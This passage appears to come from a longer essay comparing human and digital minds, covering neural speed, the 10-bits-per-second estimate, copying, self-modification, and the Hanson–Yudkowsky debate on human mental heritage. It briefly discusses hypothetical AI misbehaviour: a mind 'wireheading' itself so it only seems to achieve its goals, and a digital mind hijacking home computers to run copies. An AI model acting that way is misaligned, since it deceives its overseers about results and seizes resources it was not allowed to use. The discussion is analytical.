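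The body may also have shaped the brain's timing. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (Jiang, 2026) reports that brain volume varies several thousandfold among mammals, yet the rhythms of brain activity have nearly the same frequencies in all of them. The neuroscientist György Buzsáki suggests that muscles are the reason. The proteins that contract a muscle hardly differ between mammals, so commands have to reach the muscles within similar times whatever the size of the brain. If he is right, a brain that ran ten times faster would have been of little use to an animal with ordinary muscles, but this limit would not apply to a machine that only answers letters.

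People also seem able to follow only one train of thought at a time. Even chess grandmasters consider moves one after another, though examining them all at once would be a great advantage. Zheng and Meister (2024), in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, trace this limit to early sea animals, whose brains existed to steer them towards the smell of food. Such an animal could swim in only one direction at a time, so it had no use for several plans at once. This explanation is a guess, and Meister told Scientific American that the reason people can't think many thoughts in parallel is still "a deep mystery".

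### Ten bits per second

Zheng and Meister also estimate the speed of that one train of thought, putting human behaviour at about 10 bits per second. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question with two equally likely answers. A fast typist, for example, produces 120 words a minute, or about 10 characters a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit, which gives 10 bits per second. According to an interview in The Transmitter, this means the typist could produce any of about 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, since ten yes-or-no questions are enough to pick out one of 1,000.

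Slow fingers don't seem to explain this low rate. In blindfolded speedcubing, competitors study a Rubik's cube and then solve it without looking. One record holder studied an arrangement that carries 65 bits in about 5.5 seconds, or about 12 bits per second. A memory champion who learned the order of a pack of cards in 12.74 seconds managed about 18 bits per second, and one who memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes managed about 5. The colour-sensing cells in a single eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, so the brain discards almost everything the eye sends it.

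The estimate is rough. The measured tasks range from about 5 to 50 bits per second, and part of that spread comes from different assumptions about how predictable language is. Zheng and Meister's table lists speech at 39 bits per second and listening to English at 13, although people understand one another at the speed they talk.

A more serious objection is that the measure counts only deliberate choices. The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight", according to Case Western Reserve University's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025), but said that counting unconscious processes such as walking could give much higher rates. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Angle calculates that describing a person's posture with 14 groups of joints, each in one of 10 positions and updated 10 times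 a second, takes about 465 bits per second. Angle's company makes brain implants, so he has an interest in the brain having more to transmit, but the arithmetic is easy to check. The figure is an upper limit, since joints don't move independently or jump between positions at random.

Zheng and Meister anticipate a related objection, that the brain absorbs far more from its surroundings than people can report. They cite experiments in which kittens grew up seeing only roughly vertical stripes. The kittens' visual wiring adapted, but narrowing the range of angles from 180 degrees to 40 conveys only about 2 bits. This is a good reply about the statistics of scenes, but it doesn't address Sauerbrei's point about walking, which concerns the control of movement.

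Jiang explains the gap by returning to the cube. Deciding which face to turn takes a few bits. Gripping the cube, coordinating the fingers and correcting a slip involve far more detail, but none of it counts because it all serves the same decision. For premise 1, this means the 10-bit figure describes office work better than plumbing. A robot plumber would have to compute the movements that human plumbers make without thinking.

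Even for office work, bits per second don't measure how much thinking a task needs. A chess grandmaster who spends two minutes choosing among 30 legal moves produces about 5 bits, or 0.04 bits per second. By that standard the grandmaster is 250 times slower than a typist. Zheng and Meister expect machines to excel at every human task simply because computing power doubles every two years. Their measurements can't support such a broad conclusion, because a machine could produce text at a thousand times the human rate and still choose bad moves.

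### From the speed of neurons to the speed of thought

A 2-gigahertz processor core performs 2 billion steps a second, 10 million times a neuron's 200 firings a second. If thinking sped up by the same factor, a machine could do a year's thinking in about three seconds. Signals also travel faster in wires, at around 200 million metres a second, which is 2 million times the speed of about 100 metres a second in the fastest nerve fibres.

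A processor core can run 10 million times faster than a neuron and still, by a rough estimate, be far slower than a whole brain, mainly because the brain has so many parts working at once. Yudkowsky counts about 10<sup>14</sup> synapses, the junctions through which neurons pass signals, and treats each signal as roughly one arithmetic operation. Neurons in the cortex usually fire only a few times a second, so the brain performs perhaps 10<sup>14</sup> to 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. A single core doing one operation per step performs 2 × 10<sup>9</sup>, at least 50,000 times fewer.

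Chips designed for AI close the gap by also doing many operations at once. Nvidia's H100, introduced in 2022, performs about 10<sup>15</sup> a second, but data has to reach the processing units fast enough to keep up. *On the Role of Speed in Technological and Biological Information Transfer* (Végh and Berki, 2022) argues that any realistic account of computing, in brains or machines, has to include the time information takes to travel between the parts.

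DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model from 2025, uses about 37 billion of its parameters for each token it writes. An H100 chip takes about 11 milliseconds to read those parameters from its memory if each is stored in one byte. A 2-gigahertz core could run 22 million steps in that time. Companies can divide a model among several chips to read it faster, but the chips must then exchange results many times for every token.

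The result is fast by human standards, but not close to millions of times faster. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI services, measured most leading models in 2025 at roughly 50 to 200 tokens a second. At 100 tokens a second, or about 75 words, a model writes nearly 40 times faster than the typist. But a reasoning model uses much of that output to work through the problem. DeepSeek reported that the May 2025 version of R1 used an average of 23,000 tokens on each problem from the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong high-school students. At 100 tokens a second, that takes just under four minutes. Students have three hours for 15 problems, or 12 minutes each, so the model is about three times as fast as the time limit requires.

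Part of this slowness comes from a choice to let the model reason for longer. The January version of R1 used about 12,000 tokens per problem, and DeepSeek said that the extra reasoning in the later version came with a rise in accuracy from 70 to 87.5 percent. DeepSeek has since replaced both versions, and a newer model may need fewer tokens or write them faster. But to be a million times faster than the students, it would have to finish each problem in less than a thousandth of a second, and at 100 tokens a second, writing a single token takes a hundredth of a second.

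Machines gain more from working on many problems at once. A company can run thousands of copies of R1 on thousands of problems and get all the answers in the time one problem takes. When models read a document, they also process it largely in parallel, so they can take in a long report in seconds. This greatly increases the amount of work they can do, but it helps less when each step of a problem depends on the last.

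They also help less when results take a long time to arrive. Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, points out that biologists can't speed up a cell's metabolism, so many experiments will take weeks however fast the scientist thinks. Simulations can replace some of these experiments, but Kelly argues that a simulation runs faster than the real thing only by leaving something out, and someone then has to check in real time that the missing part didn't matter.

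### Size, memory and copying

A brain can't grow to suit its workload. By the estimates Yudkowsky cites, the capacity of our ancestors' prefrontal cortex, which is important for planning, took about 5 million years to increase sixfold relative to that of other primates. If computing power doubles every 18 months, it increases sixfold in 3.9 years, and a project with enough money can buy the increase immediately. People compensate by working in groups, but then they have to explain things to one another. Yudkowsky remarks that six humans have a fair advantage over one, but that one human has a tremendous advantage over six chimpanzees.

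The difficulty with adding hardware is that some work has to happen in order. Sotala cites Amdahl's law, which gives the most that extra processors can speed up a fixed task. If a fraction *f* of the task can run in parallel, *n* processors make it faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*).

When 90 percent of a task can run in parallel, a thousand processors make it only about 9.9 times faster, because the remaining tenth still takes the same amount of time. Sotala notes that extra processors can instead be used to work on a larger problem, or perhaps to consider more things at once. These uses also have diminishing returns. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues found that using ten times as much computation to train a language model reduced its prediction error by only about 11 percent.

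The brain's synapses could in principle store about 50 terabytes, but Zheng and Meister calculate that someone who learned 10 bits every second for 100 years, without sleeping, would take in less than 4 gigabytes. The whole human genome adds less than 1 gigabyte. A person's total would therefore be under 5 gigabytes, while R1's parameters alone fill about 700.

The 4-gigabyte figure is probably too low, since it leaves out what the brain stores about the movements that the 10-bit measure doesn't count. A large store also doesn't guarantee a good memory. A computer can keep a billion pages without error, but people can use computers too, and a language model's parameters hold only an imperfect digest of the text it was trained on. Most models also stop learning once their developers release them, while people keep learning all the time. Models can use notes from earlier conversations, but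 their parameters don't change unless someone trains them again, which can damage older skills.

The clearest advantage of a digital mind is that it can be copied. Sotala puts the cost of raising an American child at $216,000 to $252,000 over 18 years, before most professional training begins. R1's parameters take about nine minutes to copy over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, and the copy has all the original's knowledge. Each copy still needs hardware to run on. In 2012 Sotala considered a digital mind that hijacked as many home computers as the largest known networks of infected machines. He assumed computers a hundred times more powerful than those of the day and a mind needing 10<sup>13</sup> operations a second, and estimated that the network could run about 12,000 copies, only as many workers as a medium-sized company has.

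Copies of a mind don't necessarily cooperate. If a person who resents the boring part of a project makes ten copies of themselves, the copies will resent it too. Sotala thinks designers might avoid this by building minds without self-interest. He also suggests that some emulations might accept being deleted as long as other copies of them survive.

### Sharing skills and rewriting minds

People pass on what they know through speech, writing and demonstration, and every student has to learn it from scratch. Jiang doubts that a brain implant could change this for physical skills. A pattern of activity from a pianist's brain would help someone else only if it fitted that person's hands, muscles, senses and way of correcting mistakes. Jiang sets aside whether purely factual knowledge might be easier to transfer.

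Copies of a language model have no such mismatch, because they have identical parameters. In 2021 Edward Hu and colleagues at Microsoft introduced LoRA, a finetuning method that stores what a model learns in a small add-on file. Anyone can attach this file to another copy of the same base model, which can then do what the first copy learned to do without further training.

An add-on made for one model won't work with another that has a different structure. Two add-ons can also interfere with each other, so sharing is easiest when one copy has done all the learning. Models from different companies usually exchange information as text, as people do, but faster. Sotala therefore expects skills to transfer only to the extent that they come in separable modules.

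Self-modification would be the most powerful advantage. A digital mind could in principle inspect and edit its own workings and turn down its boredom during tedious tasks, neither of which people can do. To illustrate the gains from better software, Sotala cites a production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster hardware accounted for a factor of about 1,000, and better algorithms accounted for the remaining factor of 43,000.

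The 43,000-fold improvement came from mathematicians finding better algorithms for one clearly stated problem, so it doesn't show that a mind could find similar improvements in itself. A planning program consists of instructions that a programmer wrote and can read, while a neural network's parameters come from training. Sotala says that most of a built mind's advantages depend on minds being easy to understand and modify, and that they shrink if intelligence is a collection of special tricks with no simple theory behind it.

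A mind might still improve itself without that understanding, by making thousands of altered copies and keeping the ones that do best. The difficulty is deciding what "best" means. Sotala describes *wireheading*, in which a mind changes itself so that it seems to be achieving its goals when it isn't. In his example, an emulation relieves its grief by making itself believe its dead friends are alive, and afterwards it may see no reason to undo the change. Extensive testing would catch some of these failures but would also slow the improvement.

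### Hardware or design

Emulations help to sort these advantages, since an emulated human brain would share the ones that come from running on a computer.

| Advantage | Would an emulated brain share it? | Main source |
|---|---|---|
| Running faster | Yes, on a powerful enough computer | Hardware |
| Copies and backups | Yes | Hardware |
| Never working tired | Yes, by restarting from a rested copy | Hardware |
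| Using extra processors | For more speed or more copies, but not automatically for a larger working memory | Both |
| Self-modification | Mostly by trial and error on copies | Both |
| Exact, expandable memory | Only by looking things up, as people do | Design |
| Several trains of thought at once | Not within one mind | Design |
| Adding a single skill from a file | Only if someone can isolate the skill in a brain | Design |
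| Needing less computation | No | Design |

The top three rows include the advantages that make machines most attractive as workers. A business that could run a thousand tireless copies of its best accountant at high speed would hardly care that each had a human memory. These rows support the claim that digital minds of some kind would outcompete living people, but not that purpose-built minds would outcompete human mental software on the same computers.

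The last row is the strongest case for design. Sotala reports estimates that emulating a brain in real time would take 10<sup>18</sup> to 10<sup>25</sup> operations a second, while a purpose-built mind might need only 10<sup>11</sup> to 10<sup>14</sup>. The emulation needs more because it also has to simulate cells. Even the closest two figures differ by a factor of 10,000, so the computing power needed for one emulation would run 10,000 purpose-built workers.

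All of these numbers are uncertain. The estimates for purpose-built minds come from researchers who had never built one. Much of the difference might also disappear if brain emulation researchers learned which details of a cell they could safely ignore.

### Evolved and engineered devices

Flight is one of the few tasks for which both natural selection and engineers have produced many working designs. Around 2020, AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, compared two animals with nine flying machines, from early aeroplanes to modern airliners. It measured efficiency as weight times distance moved, divided by energy used. The better animal, the wandering albatross, was between 2 and 8 times as efficient as the best machine. When AI Impacts ignored weight and compared only distance per unit of energy, the monarch butterfly flew at least 3,000 times as far as any machine.

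The butterfly wins mostly because it is small, and moving half a gram takes very little energy. The albatross's win is more impressive, but the wind supplies much of the energy for its soaring flight, and a glider pilot can also soar without burning fuel. A century of engineering has brought aircraft somewhere near the best animals in efficiency, while making them far faster and able to carry hundreds of passengers, which is why people use them. Kelly calls propellers on fixed wings "alien flying" because nothing in biology flies that way, and he expects artificial minds to be alien in the same sense.

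The brain's efficiency is harder to measure because nobody knows how much computing it does. It runs on about 20 watts, while an H100 chip uses up to 700 watts to perform about 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second. Joseph Carlsmith, in a 2020 report for the funder Open Philanthropy, judged that this many operations would more likely than not be enough to match the brain's abilities, given the right software. On that estimate, the brain is 35 times as efficient as the chip. Carlsmith also took 10<sup>13</sup> and 10<sup>17</sup> seriously as possibilities. The lower figure would make the brain about a third as efficient as the chip, and the higher one would make it 3,500 times as efficient.

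For life as a whole, *Life's Energy and Information* cites an even larger estimate, that living things compute about a billion times more efficiently than supercomputers. But the underlying figure for how much they compute assumes that they work at close to the greatest efficiency physics allows, so it can't also be evidence that they do. The paper cites separate evidence from the way cells build proteins, and it acknowledges that everything depends on what counts as a computation. A cell assembles proteins with almost no waste, but it can't do a task like accounting.

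The brain is therefore probably more efficient, though perhaps not by much, and this matters little to an employer. At 15 cents per kilowatt-hour, running an H100 for an hour uses about 10 cents' worth of electricity. Even if replacing one person took ten such chips, the electricity would cost only about a dollar an hour. Natural selection had to limit the brain's energy use because our ancestors could starve, whereas a data centre can buy more electricity.

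### Whether every mind faces trade-offs

Kelly denies that any built mind could be better than ours in every respect. He argues that engineers can't optimise everything at once, so a mind that does many things will do each of them worse than a specialist would. In *The Iron Law Of Intelligence*, the evolutionary psychologist Tooby (2015) makes the stronger claim that any program that makes a mind clever about one thing makes it stupid about others. He thinks minds become more capable only by combining many specialised programs, and that there is no master algorithm to discover.

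The "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready developed in the 1990s, give this intuition a mathematical basis. They show that all methods of prediction or search do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. Suppose a program has to guess the next digit in a string of ones and zeros. For every string in which its guess is right, there is another that is identical up to that point but has the other digit next. Averaged over all strings, the program is therefore right 50 percent of the time, the same as flipping a coin.

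In the real world, however, some problems occur more often than others. After a million sunrises, a program that predicts another will beat one that predicts darkness, except in imaginary worlds. The theorem therefore rules out a mind that is best at every imaginable task, but not one that is better than people at everything they are paid to do.

*There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive* makes a similar reply to Kelly and to the neuroscientist Erik Hoel, who had extended Kelly's argument. Many of the brain's trade-offs come from biology. A brain has to save energy, resist disease and keep its owner socially accepted, and a machine could give up all of this in exchange for better reasoning. People who do well on one kind of mental test also tend to do well on others, which is the opposite of what we would expect if mental abilities were, as Hoel pictured them, sliders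 where raising one lowers most of the others.

That correlation shows only that people differ in something that helps many abilities at once, such as good health in childhood. The sliders might still appear in a mind that was already close to its limits. The blog post is more convincing when it says that nobody knows where the limits for machines are. We can't work them out from what we know about brains, and some limits will apply to any mind. A commenter on the post gives the example of sorting a list by comparing its items. Mathematicians have proved that this takes a minimum number of comparisons, however intelligent the sorter is. For a million items in random order, the minimum is nearly 20 million on average.

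Language models have since weakened Tooby's claim. A single training method, applied to a very large network and a lot of text, has produced systems that translate, write programs and explain tax law, and improving them at one of these tasks has often helped with the others. Kelly's more modest point has held up better, since specialised chess programs still beat general language models at chess while using far less computation. But a general model can match a chess program by running it and copying its moves. A person with a laptop can do the same, but only as fast as they can read the moves off the screen.

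## The argument from accumulated human heritage

A mind with many design faults can still be hard to replace if it also contains a great deal that works and that nobody knows how to rebuild. This is the starting point of Hanson's objection to premise 3, which says that nothing else in human minds makes up for their faults. He has made the case in pieces over many years. Put together, it runs:

1. Most of a mind's ability comes from a large stock of specific, useful parts, and little of it from a few general principles.
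2. Evolution and culture found these parts, and good ways of combining them, through a very long search.
3. The parts have adapted to one another, and languages, firms and laws have adapted to them, so changing one means changing many.
4. Building something as good from scratch would therefore cost far more than copying and adjusting what exists.
5. Computers will eventually run human mental software, which will remove its handicap in hardware.

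Therefore descendants of human mental software will keep a large share of mental work for a long time.

The conclusion is about software and offers living people little comfort. Hanson points out in *Why Age of Em Will Happen* that chips have long been improving rapidly while brains have not. This is true across all kinds of mental work, so he grants that humans might "quickly lose most everywhere". He also expects emulations to displace most human workers over a short period, and to take over from other software many jobs that people had recently lost to it.

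### Content and architecture

In "Two Visions of Heritage", a post from his 2008 debate with Yudkowsky, Hanson describes our inheritance as all the innovations in the design of cells, bodies and minds, and in the habits of hunting, farming and industry. He says most of these innovations are *content*, the many particular skills, facts and habits that accumulate within an *architecture*, or general structure, and that architectures change much less often. He thought his own era "might get lucky and pass on an architectural change or two".

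He doesn't expect every part of the inheritance to last. Newer layers grow faster than older ones, so people switch to them when they can, as they did when farming replaced hunting. Emulations would give up the biological layer and keep the mental one. He wrote that people could later make AIs by moving the content of minds into new architectures.

Yudkowsky, who rejected Hanson's summary of his views, answered that intelligence is about being able to learn many things rather than knowing many things. His example of the wrong approach was Cyc, which Hanson liked. The project began in 1984 and employed people to enter common-sense facts into a database one at a time. Yudkowsky thought that intelligence was mostly architecture, and that architecture came mostly from deep insights. He gave the example of Bayes nets, diagrams of what causes what. A program with such a diagram can work out, without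 anyone entering the conclusions separately, that wet grass makes rain more likely and that then finding the sprinkler on makes rain less likely again.

He thought that a few programmers acting as teachers, and later a huge pool of electronic text and other records, would provide enough data. The two men therefore disagreed about proportions, and neither could measure them.

Yudkowsky and Hanson both appealed to chimpanzees but drew different lessons. Yudkowsky noted that a human brain has only about four times the volume of a chimpanzee's and a very similar design, yet people are far more powerful. He concluded that modest improvements in a mind can bring enormous gains. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), Hanson said that language and culture came from several modest improvements to the brain, with no clear change of architecture. He added that evidence of an important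 architectural difference between humans and other primates could change his mind.

Suzana Herculano-Houzel and colleagues reported in 2009 that the human brain has about 86 billion neurons, roughly the number expected for a primate with a brain that size. This favours Hanson on architecture. But if evolution got from apes to people largely by enlarging an existing design, then adding hardware yields large gains, as Yudkowsky believed. Most of what people can do and chimpanzees can't comes from content learned from other people, though chimpanzees raised in human homes don't learn it.

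### Why large animals consist of small cells

*Humans Cells In Multicellular Future Minds?* uses biology to show how an old design can survive despite being wasteful. For a very long time, every living thing was a single cell, and the parts of cells became well adapted to one another. Evolution later produced large animals by grouping small cells together instead of making cells bigger. Cells can vary a good deal in size (a human egg has about 100,000 times the volume of a sperm), but stretching the design to the size of a dog was apparently too hard.

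The result looks wasteful because each cell duplicates work that could be shared. Each keeps its own outer barrier and controls what crosses it, although it no longer lives alone in a hostile environment. It also has its own sensors and makes most of what it needs.

Hanson attributes this to *entrenchment*, which happens when a system persists because many others have adapted to it. In *Opinion Entrenchment*, he observes that genes change much less when they belong to a large and valuable system of genes. He sees the same thing in his university's division into disciplines, classes and assignments, which once made sense but now mostly reflects inertia. A better design for large animals may exist, but evolution hasn't found one in half a billion years, and the search might take almost as long as the search for the small cell did. Hanson suggests that future designers may likewise prefer to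 reuse human minds and add other software around them, much as an animal has bone and blood fluid as well as cells.

The example works only if small cells are a poor design, but they have at least one physical advantage. A protein drifting at random through a cell takes about 2 seconds to travel 10 micrometres, a typical cell's width. The time rises with the square of the distance, so drifting a metre would take more than 500 years. Large cells can overcome this by pumping their contents along, and some *Caulerpa* seaweeds grow as single cells more than 2 metres long. Cells this large are rare, however, and none of them has to pursue food.

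A commenter on the post added that having many cells provides spares, and doubted that molecular-scale chemistry gains much from larger equipment. Hanson appears to have replied that standard engineering calculations suggest it does. If the commenter is right, small cells survive because they are a good design, so they aren't evidence that an inferior design can survive competition with a better one.

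Another commenter pointed out that cells lose much of their independence when they join a body. They respond to signals from their neighbours, even signals to kill themselves, so human minds might need equally drastic changes to work as parts of something larger. Hanson thought that people could put aside their own interests with only modest modification, as they already do in existing organisations. But biology sometimes makes larger changes. More than four-fifths of the cells in a human body, by number, are red blood cells, which expel their nucleus as they mature and can no longer make proteins. If human minds are altered that much for reuse in future minds, it may be hard to recognise anything human in the result.

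### Tangled brains and modular programs

Programmers try to make their work *modular*, dividing it into parts that depend on one another as little as possible, so that they can change one part without breaking the rest. They also use *abstraction*, replacing several similar pieces of code with one more general piece. According to Hanson, in *How Does Brain Code Differ?*, brains are less modular than ordinary software but have better abstraction, because space was scarce as they evolved.

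Suppose a brain needs ten mental tools, each of which would take up 100 units of space on its own. If 60 of those units do much the same thing in every tool, sharing one copy reduces the total from 1,000 units to 460, but any change to the shared part then affects all ten tools. A programmer with plenty of storage would accept the 1,000 units and write an eleventh tool in a new file. To add one, evolution could only grow a bigger brain, delete something old or find a more compact arrangement. Hanson thinks that so much compacting has left people with an extremely well-integrated set of tools that are each useful in many situations but very hard to separate.

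This would help explain why software ages badly. Programmers say that code *rots* when repeated changes make it so fragile that rewriting it is easier than changing it again. In the 1970s, Meir Lehman and Laszlo Belady studied the growth of a large IBM operating system and concluded that such programs become more complex unless someone works to prevent it. In *Software Rot & the Economics of Code* (2025), a podcast interview, Hanson still holds that large programs inevitably rot. People also become less flexible with age, but he sees little sign of rot in the much older brain systems that let each new child learn.

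Hanson suggests a way to test this account. If well-integrated brains write fairly well-integrated code, then programs should write worse code, which has more separate pieces, is less organised and rots faster. A programmer replying to the post agreed that code generated automatically from a database's layout goes out of date quickly, and that people regenerate it instead of editing it.

AI coding assistants offer a harder test of Hanson's prediction. GitClear, a company that sells tools for analysing code, reported in 2025 that between 2021 and 2024 copied lines rose from 8.3 to 12.3 percent of all changed lines. Moved lines, a sign that programmers are reorganising their work, fell from about 25 percent to under 10. These figures fit the prediction, but GitClear showed only that the change coincided with the spread of AI assistants, and newer assistants may organise code better.

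Tangling also makes a brain wasteful on easy jobs, since a person has to use a whole brain even to add up a column of figures. One commenter on Hanson's *Can Human-Like Software Win?* proposed trimming emulations to suit their jobs, so that a helpline worker couldn't take offence and a programmer had no interest in sex or glory. If engineers can make such cuts cleanly, the brain is more modular than Hanson believes. Otherwise, employers will have to pay for computing that the job doesn't need.

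### Copying without understanding

People can keep using a tangled program without understanding it. In Horgan's interview *When Simulations Replace Reality*, Hanson explains this with old software. One way to move a program to a new computer is to watch what it does, guess how it works and write a replacement. Another is to write an *emulator*, which makes the new computer behave like the old one, and then run the original program unchanged. Brain emulation applies the second approach to people.

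Extracting a general design from brains would be much harder than copying them. *Critical take on The Age of Em* (2016), an email exchange involving Hanson, compares it to working out a generic financial system from dozens of tangled financial programs, given only their machine code. One participant replies that emulations won't be much like today's software, so the analogy may mislead. Still, the difficulty of understanding a brain is a much bigger obstacle to redesigning it than to copying it.

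Hanson also disputes the usual reasons for expecting human-like software to lose, such as its biases, its unreliable memory and the difficulty of modifying it. He argues that these complaints apply equally to familiar software. Respondents to his polls expected wholly new kinds of software, which would start with less past investment and fewer other systems adapted to them.

He is right that a bank's decades-old payment system can be nearly as hard to understand as a brain, and as risky to change. But the complaint about memory doesn't apply to familiar software, because a database returns a customer's address exactly as it was stored. An ordinary stock-ordering program also isn't loss-averse unless somebody programs it to be. He is still right that a list of human faults can't show that anyone will find a mind with all of our strengths and none of those faults.

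### Which work human-like minds might keep

In *A Tangled Task Future*, Hanson calls a task tangled when people must coordinate it in detail with other tasks. Checking an invoice against an order is less tangled than deciding whether to drop the supplier, because the check involves two documents while the decision affects production, prices, existing contracts and perhaps a lawsuit. He expects automation to start with the least tangled tasks, as someone untangling a pile of cables starts with the loosest.

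His list of tangled work includes management, law, regulation, planning, selling, resolving conflicts and thinking creatively. The less tangled work includes monitoring, moving objects, operating machines and repairing equipment. Since higher levels of an organisation must consider more things at once, he expects that "brains will manage big pictures, while artificial code manages details". He suggests that, as a result, very alien minds may rarely get a task broad enough to make them dangerous.

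The list has not been a good guide to the order of automation so far. Interpreting and communicating are on the tangled side, but language models could summarise a contract or draft a diplomatic letter well before any robot could repair an ordinary boiler. Hanson could reply that drafting the letter is a small part of diplomacy, and that somebody still has to decide what to offer. That reply is reasonable, but it implies that humans would keep certain decisions within occupations rather than whole occupations.

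Hanson's argument from momentum depends on timing. He argues that whatever kind of software has been doing a task gains an advantage in continuing to do it, and that each kind connects most easily with software of the same kind. Today this favours human minds. But if purpose-built systems did most office work for 20 years before the first emulation, firms and laws would have adapted to those systems, and the emulation would have to compete with an established network of them.

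### Whether designers could start again

Evolution can get stuck at a *local optimum*, a design that is better than all its near neighbours but worse than something further away. Several commenters on the post about cells objected that engineers don't have this limitation, because they can plan a large change and tolerate a bad prototype in the meantime. Hanson apparently replied that every method of searching for better designs has trouble with local optima. Intelligence helps, but escape is still not easy, and intelligent people run many systems that are stuck.

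Unix, an operating system from 1969, came up under another post as an example of software that may live on forever. Hanson seems to have added that the more an entrenched system can adapt, the less reason anyone has to switch. But the history of Unix also shows that new code can replace an entrenched system's code while keeping its conventions. Linus Torvalds wrote the core of Linux from scratch in 1991 but followed Unix's conventions, so existing programs needed little change to run on it. Linux now runs most web servers and underlies Android phones.

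To use human institutions, a purpose-built mind would have to read English, follow contract law and attend meetings, but it wouldn't need a human brain's internal structure. Hanson's point about languages, firms and laws is strong evidence that those things will last, but much weaker evidence that the minds using them will continue to resemble ours.

A commenter objected that repeating old work will soon be affordable, because the next hundred years will involve more economic work than all of previous human history. At 3 percent growth, the world would produce about 600 times this year's output over the next century. If growth had always been 3 percent, everything produced up to now would come to about 34 times this year's output. Growth was slower for most of history, so the past total is larger than that, but still far smaller than the next century's.

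Hanson prefers to count time in doublings of the economy, which strengthens the objection. Under steady growth, each doubling produces about as much as everything before it. Over five doublings, the economy produces 31 times the previous total, so redoing all past human work would take about 3 percent of the new output. A "long time" in Hanson's sense is therefore long enough for a great deal of redesign.

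He replied that the commenter expects too much of near-future design methods, and that coordination would be a problem even if the world as a whole had the resources to start again. A single firm may do better by matching existing standards than by waiting for everyone to adopt improved ones. The first reply matters more, because the brain's design came from biological evolution and may have taken far more searching than humans have done in all of history.

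Ajeya Cotra tried to estimate the computation in that search in a 2020 report for Open Philanthropy. She estimated that all the nervous systems in the history of evolution had performed about 10<sup>41</sup> operations. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing, estimated that training Grok 4, one of the largest models of 2025, took about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup>. Cotra's figure is 200 trillion times as large. The computation in the largest training runs had been growing four- to fivefold a year, and at that pace it would reach her figure in 20 to 24 years.

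That pace almost certainly can't last so long, since much of it came from spending more money on each run. But engineers shouldn't need to repeat everything evolution did. Natural selection acted mostly on traits such as digestion and resistance to disease, and genes didn't carry what each animal learned in its lifetime. Cotra's figure is best read as a rough ceiling. It suggests that Hanson is right about a blind repetition of evolution, which nobody could afford today, but it doesn't show how much a more intelligent search would cost.

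Another commenter asked how many jobs in a factory require a human body. The body is also a tangled product of evolution, and people have designed tools, doors and staircases to fit it. Factory designers still replaced much of its work with conveyor belts and presses that copy almost nothing from anatomy. Hanson notes elsewhere that machines took over physical work gradually and that people still do many important tasks by hand. The comparison therefore supports his claim about gradual change but not his claim about reuse, because the machines that took over were rarely modified bodies.

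### Trained neural networks

Hanson mostly contrasts evolved brains with programs that people write. He mentions trained software only in passing, as a small part of the total. A language model is neither of the things he compares, and it has more in common with a brain than a hand-written program does.

| Feature | Human brain | Hand-written program | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware separate from software | No | Yes | Yes |
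| Memory separate from processing | No | Yes | No, the same parameters serve both |
| Learning separate from use | No | Yes, programmers make the changes | Mostly |
| Parts that work independently | Few | Many | Few |
| Shortage of space forces tools to share | Yes | Rarely | Yes |
| Keeps working after small, scattered damage | Often | Rarely | Often |

Sharing space is the most important similarity, because Hanson uses it to explain why brains are so well integrated. In 2022 Nelson Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic trained tiny networks to store more features of their data than they had room to keep separate. When the features rarely occurred together, a network with two dimensions could store five of them by arranging them like the corners of a pentagon, though they interfered with each other somewhat. Training, like evolution, produced a compact arrangement because a wasteful one wouldn't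 fit. The training took a computer little time and didn't require any understanding of the result.

Sharing space doesn't guarantee good organisation, though. *Modularity is the Bedrock of* (2026) reports that current AI systems typically still struggle to handle situations unlike their training data, combine familiar skills in new ways and keep old skills when they learn new ones. People mostly avoid these problems, and the paper links this to the modularity of human minds. This challenges Hanson's view that brains succeed despite having little modularity.

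The two views are compatible if brains are less modular than written programs but more modular than today's neural networks. In that case, Hanson is right that the brain is flexible, but his explanation is incomplete. The brain would owe its flexibility partly to tools that work closely together and partly to boundaries that protect old skills while it learns new ones. Neural networks that lack these boundaries may rot when their developers keep retraining them, so Hanson's warning about rot could apply to them too.

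Researchers also disagree about how much of its design the brain inherits. *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* contrasts Tooby's view that evolution filled the mind with specialised programs with the view that a general learning mechanism acquires nearly all of them during life. The genome is far too small to specify every synapse, so experience must supply most of the detail. The evolved part may still be hard to find, just as a 12-digit code is short but might take a trillion guesses. If the second view is right, however, engineers have to find one good way of learning instead of thousands of separate tools, and they can leave the rest to training.

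Neural networks also weaken Hanson's claim that new kinds of software start at a disadvantage. Quanta Magazine's *AI Is Nothing Like a Brain, and That's OK* (2025) reports that in 1958 the US Navy unveiled the perceptron, an early neural network that could learn to read simple patterns of holes in a card. For much of the following half-century, hand-written programs attracted more investment and did more useful work, yet networks then overtook them at recognising images and translating languages within a few years. The neuroscientist Thomas Naselaris told the magazine that AI researchers are "discovering new routes to intelligence" rather than re-creating human biology.

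The claim that accumulated content matters still stands, since *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* describes these models as reorganising information that people created. But this evidence breaks Hanson's link between keeping the content and keeping the brain. In 2008 he expected emulations to come first and the transfer of mental content into new architectures to come later. According to Info-Tech Research Group's *AI Is Probably the End of Humanity (and Why That's OK)*, he now regards AIs as humanity's descendants. Such descendants could carry on much of the human heritage while leaving living people and emulations without work.

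## Whether machines can inherit human knowledge or do without it

Human heritage protects human minds from competition only where machines can neither copy it nor manage without it. The heritage comes in roughly four kinds, and machines have got further with some than with others:

- Brain design is the structure, and the ways of learning, that people have from birth.
- Recorded knowledge is everything people have put into books, websites, videos and databases.
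- Unwritten skill is what people pick up by practice and can't fully put into words, such as a nurse's sense that a patient is getting worse.
- Institutions fitted to people include contracts, professions and courts, which mostly assume that a person is doing the work.

An accountant needs a brain that can learn arithmetic, a copy of the tax code, a feel for which clients are hiding something, and a licence.

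### Brain design

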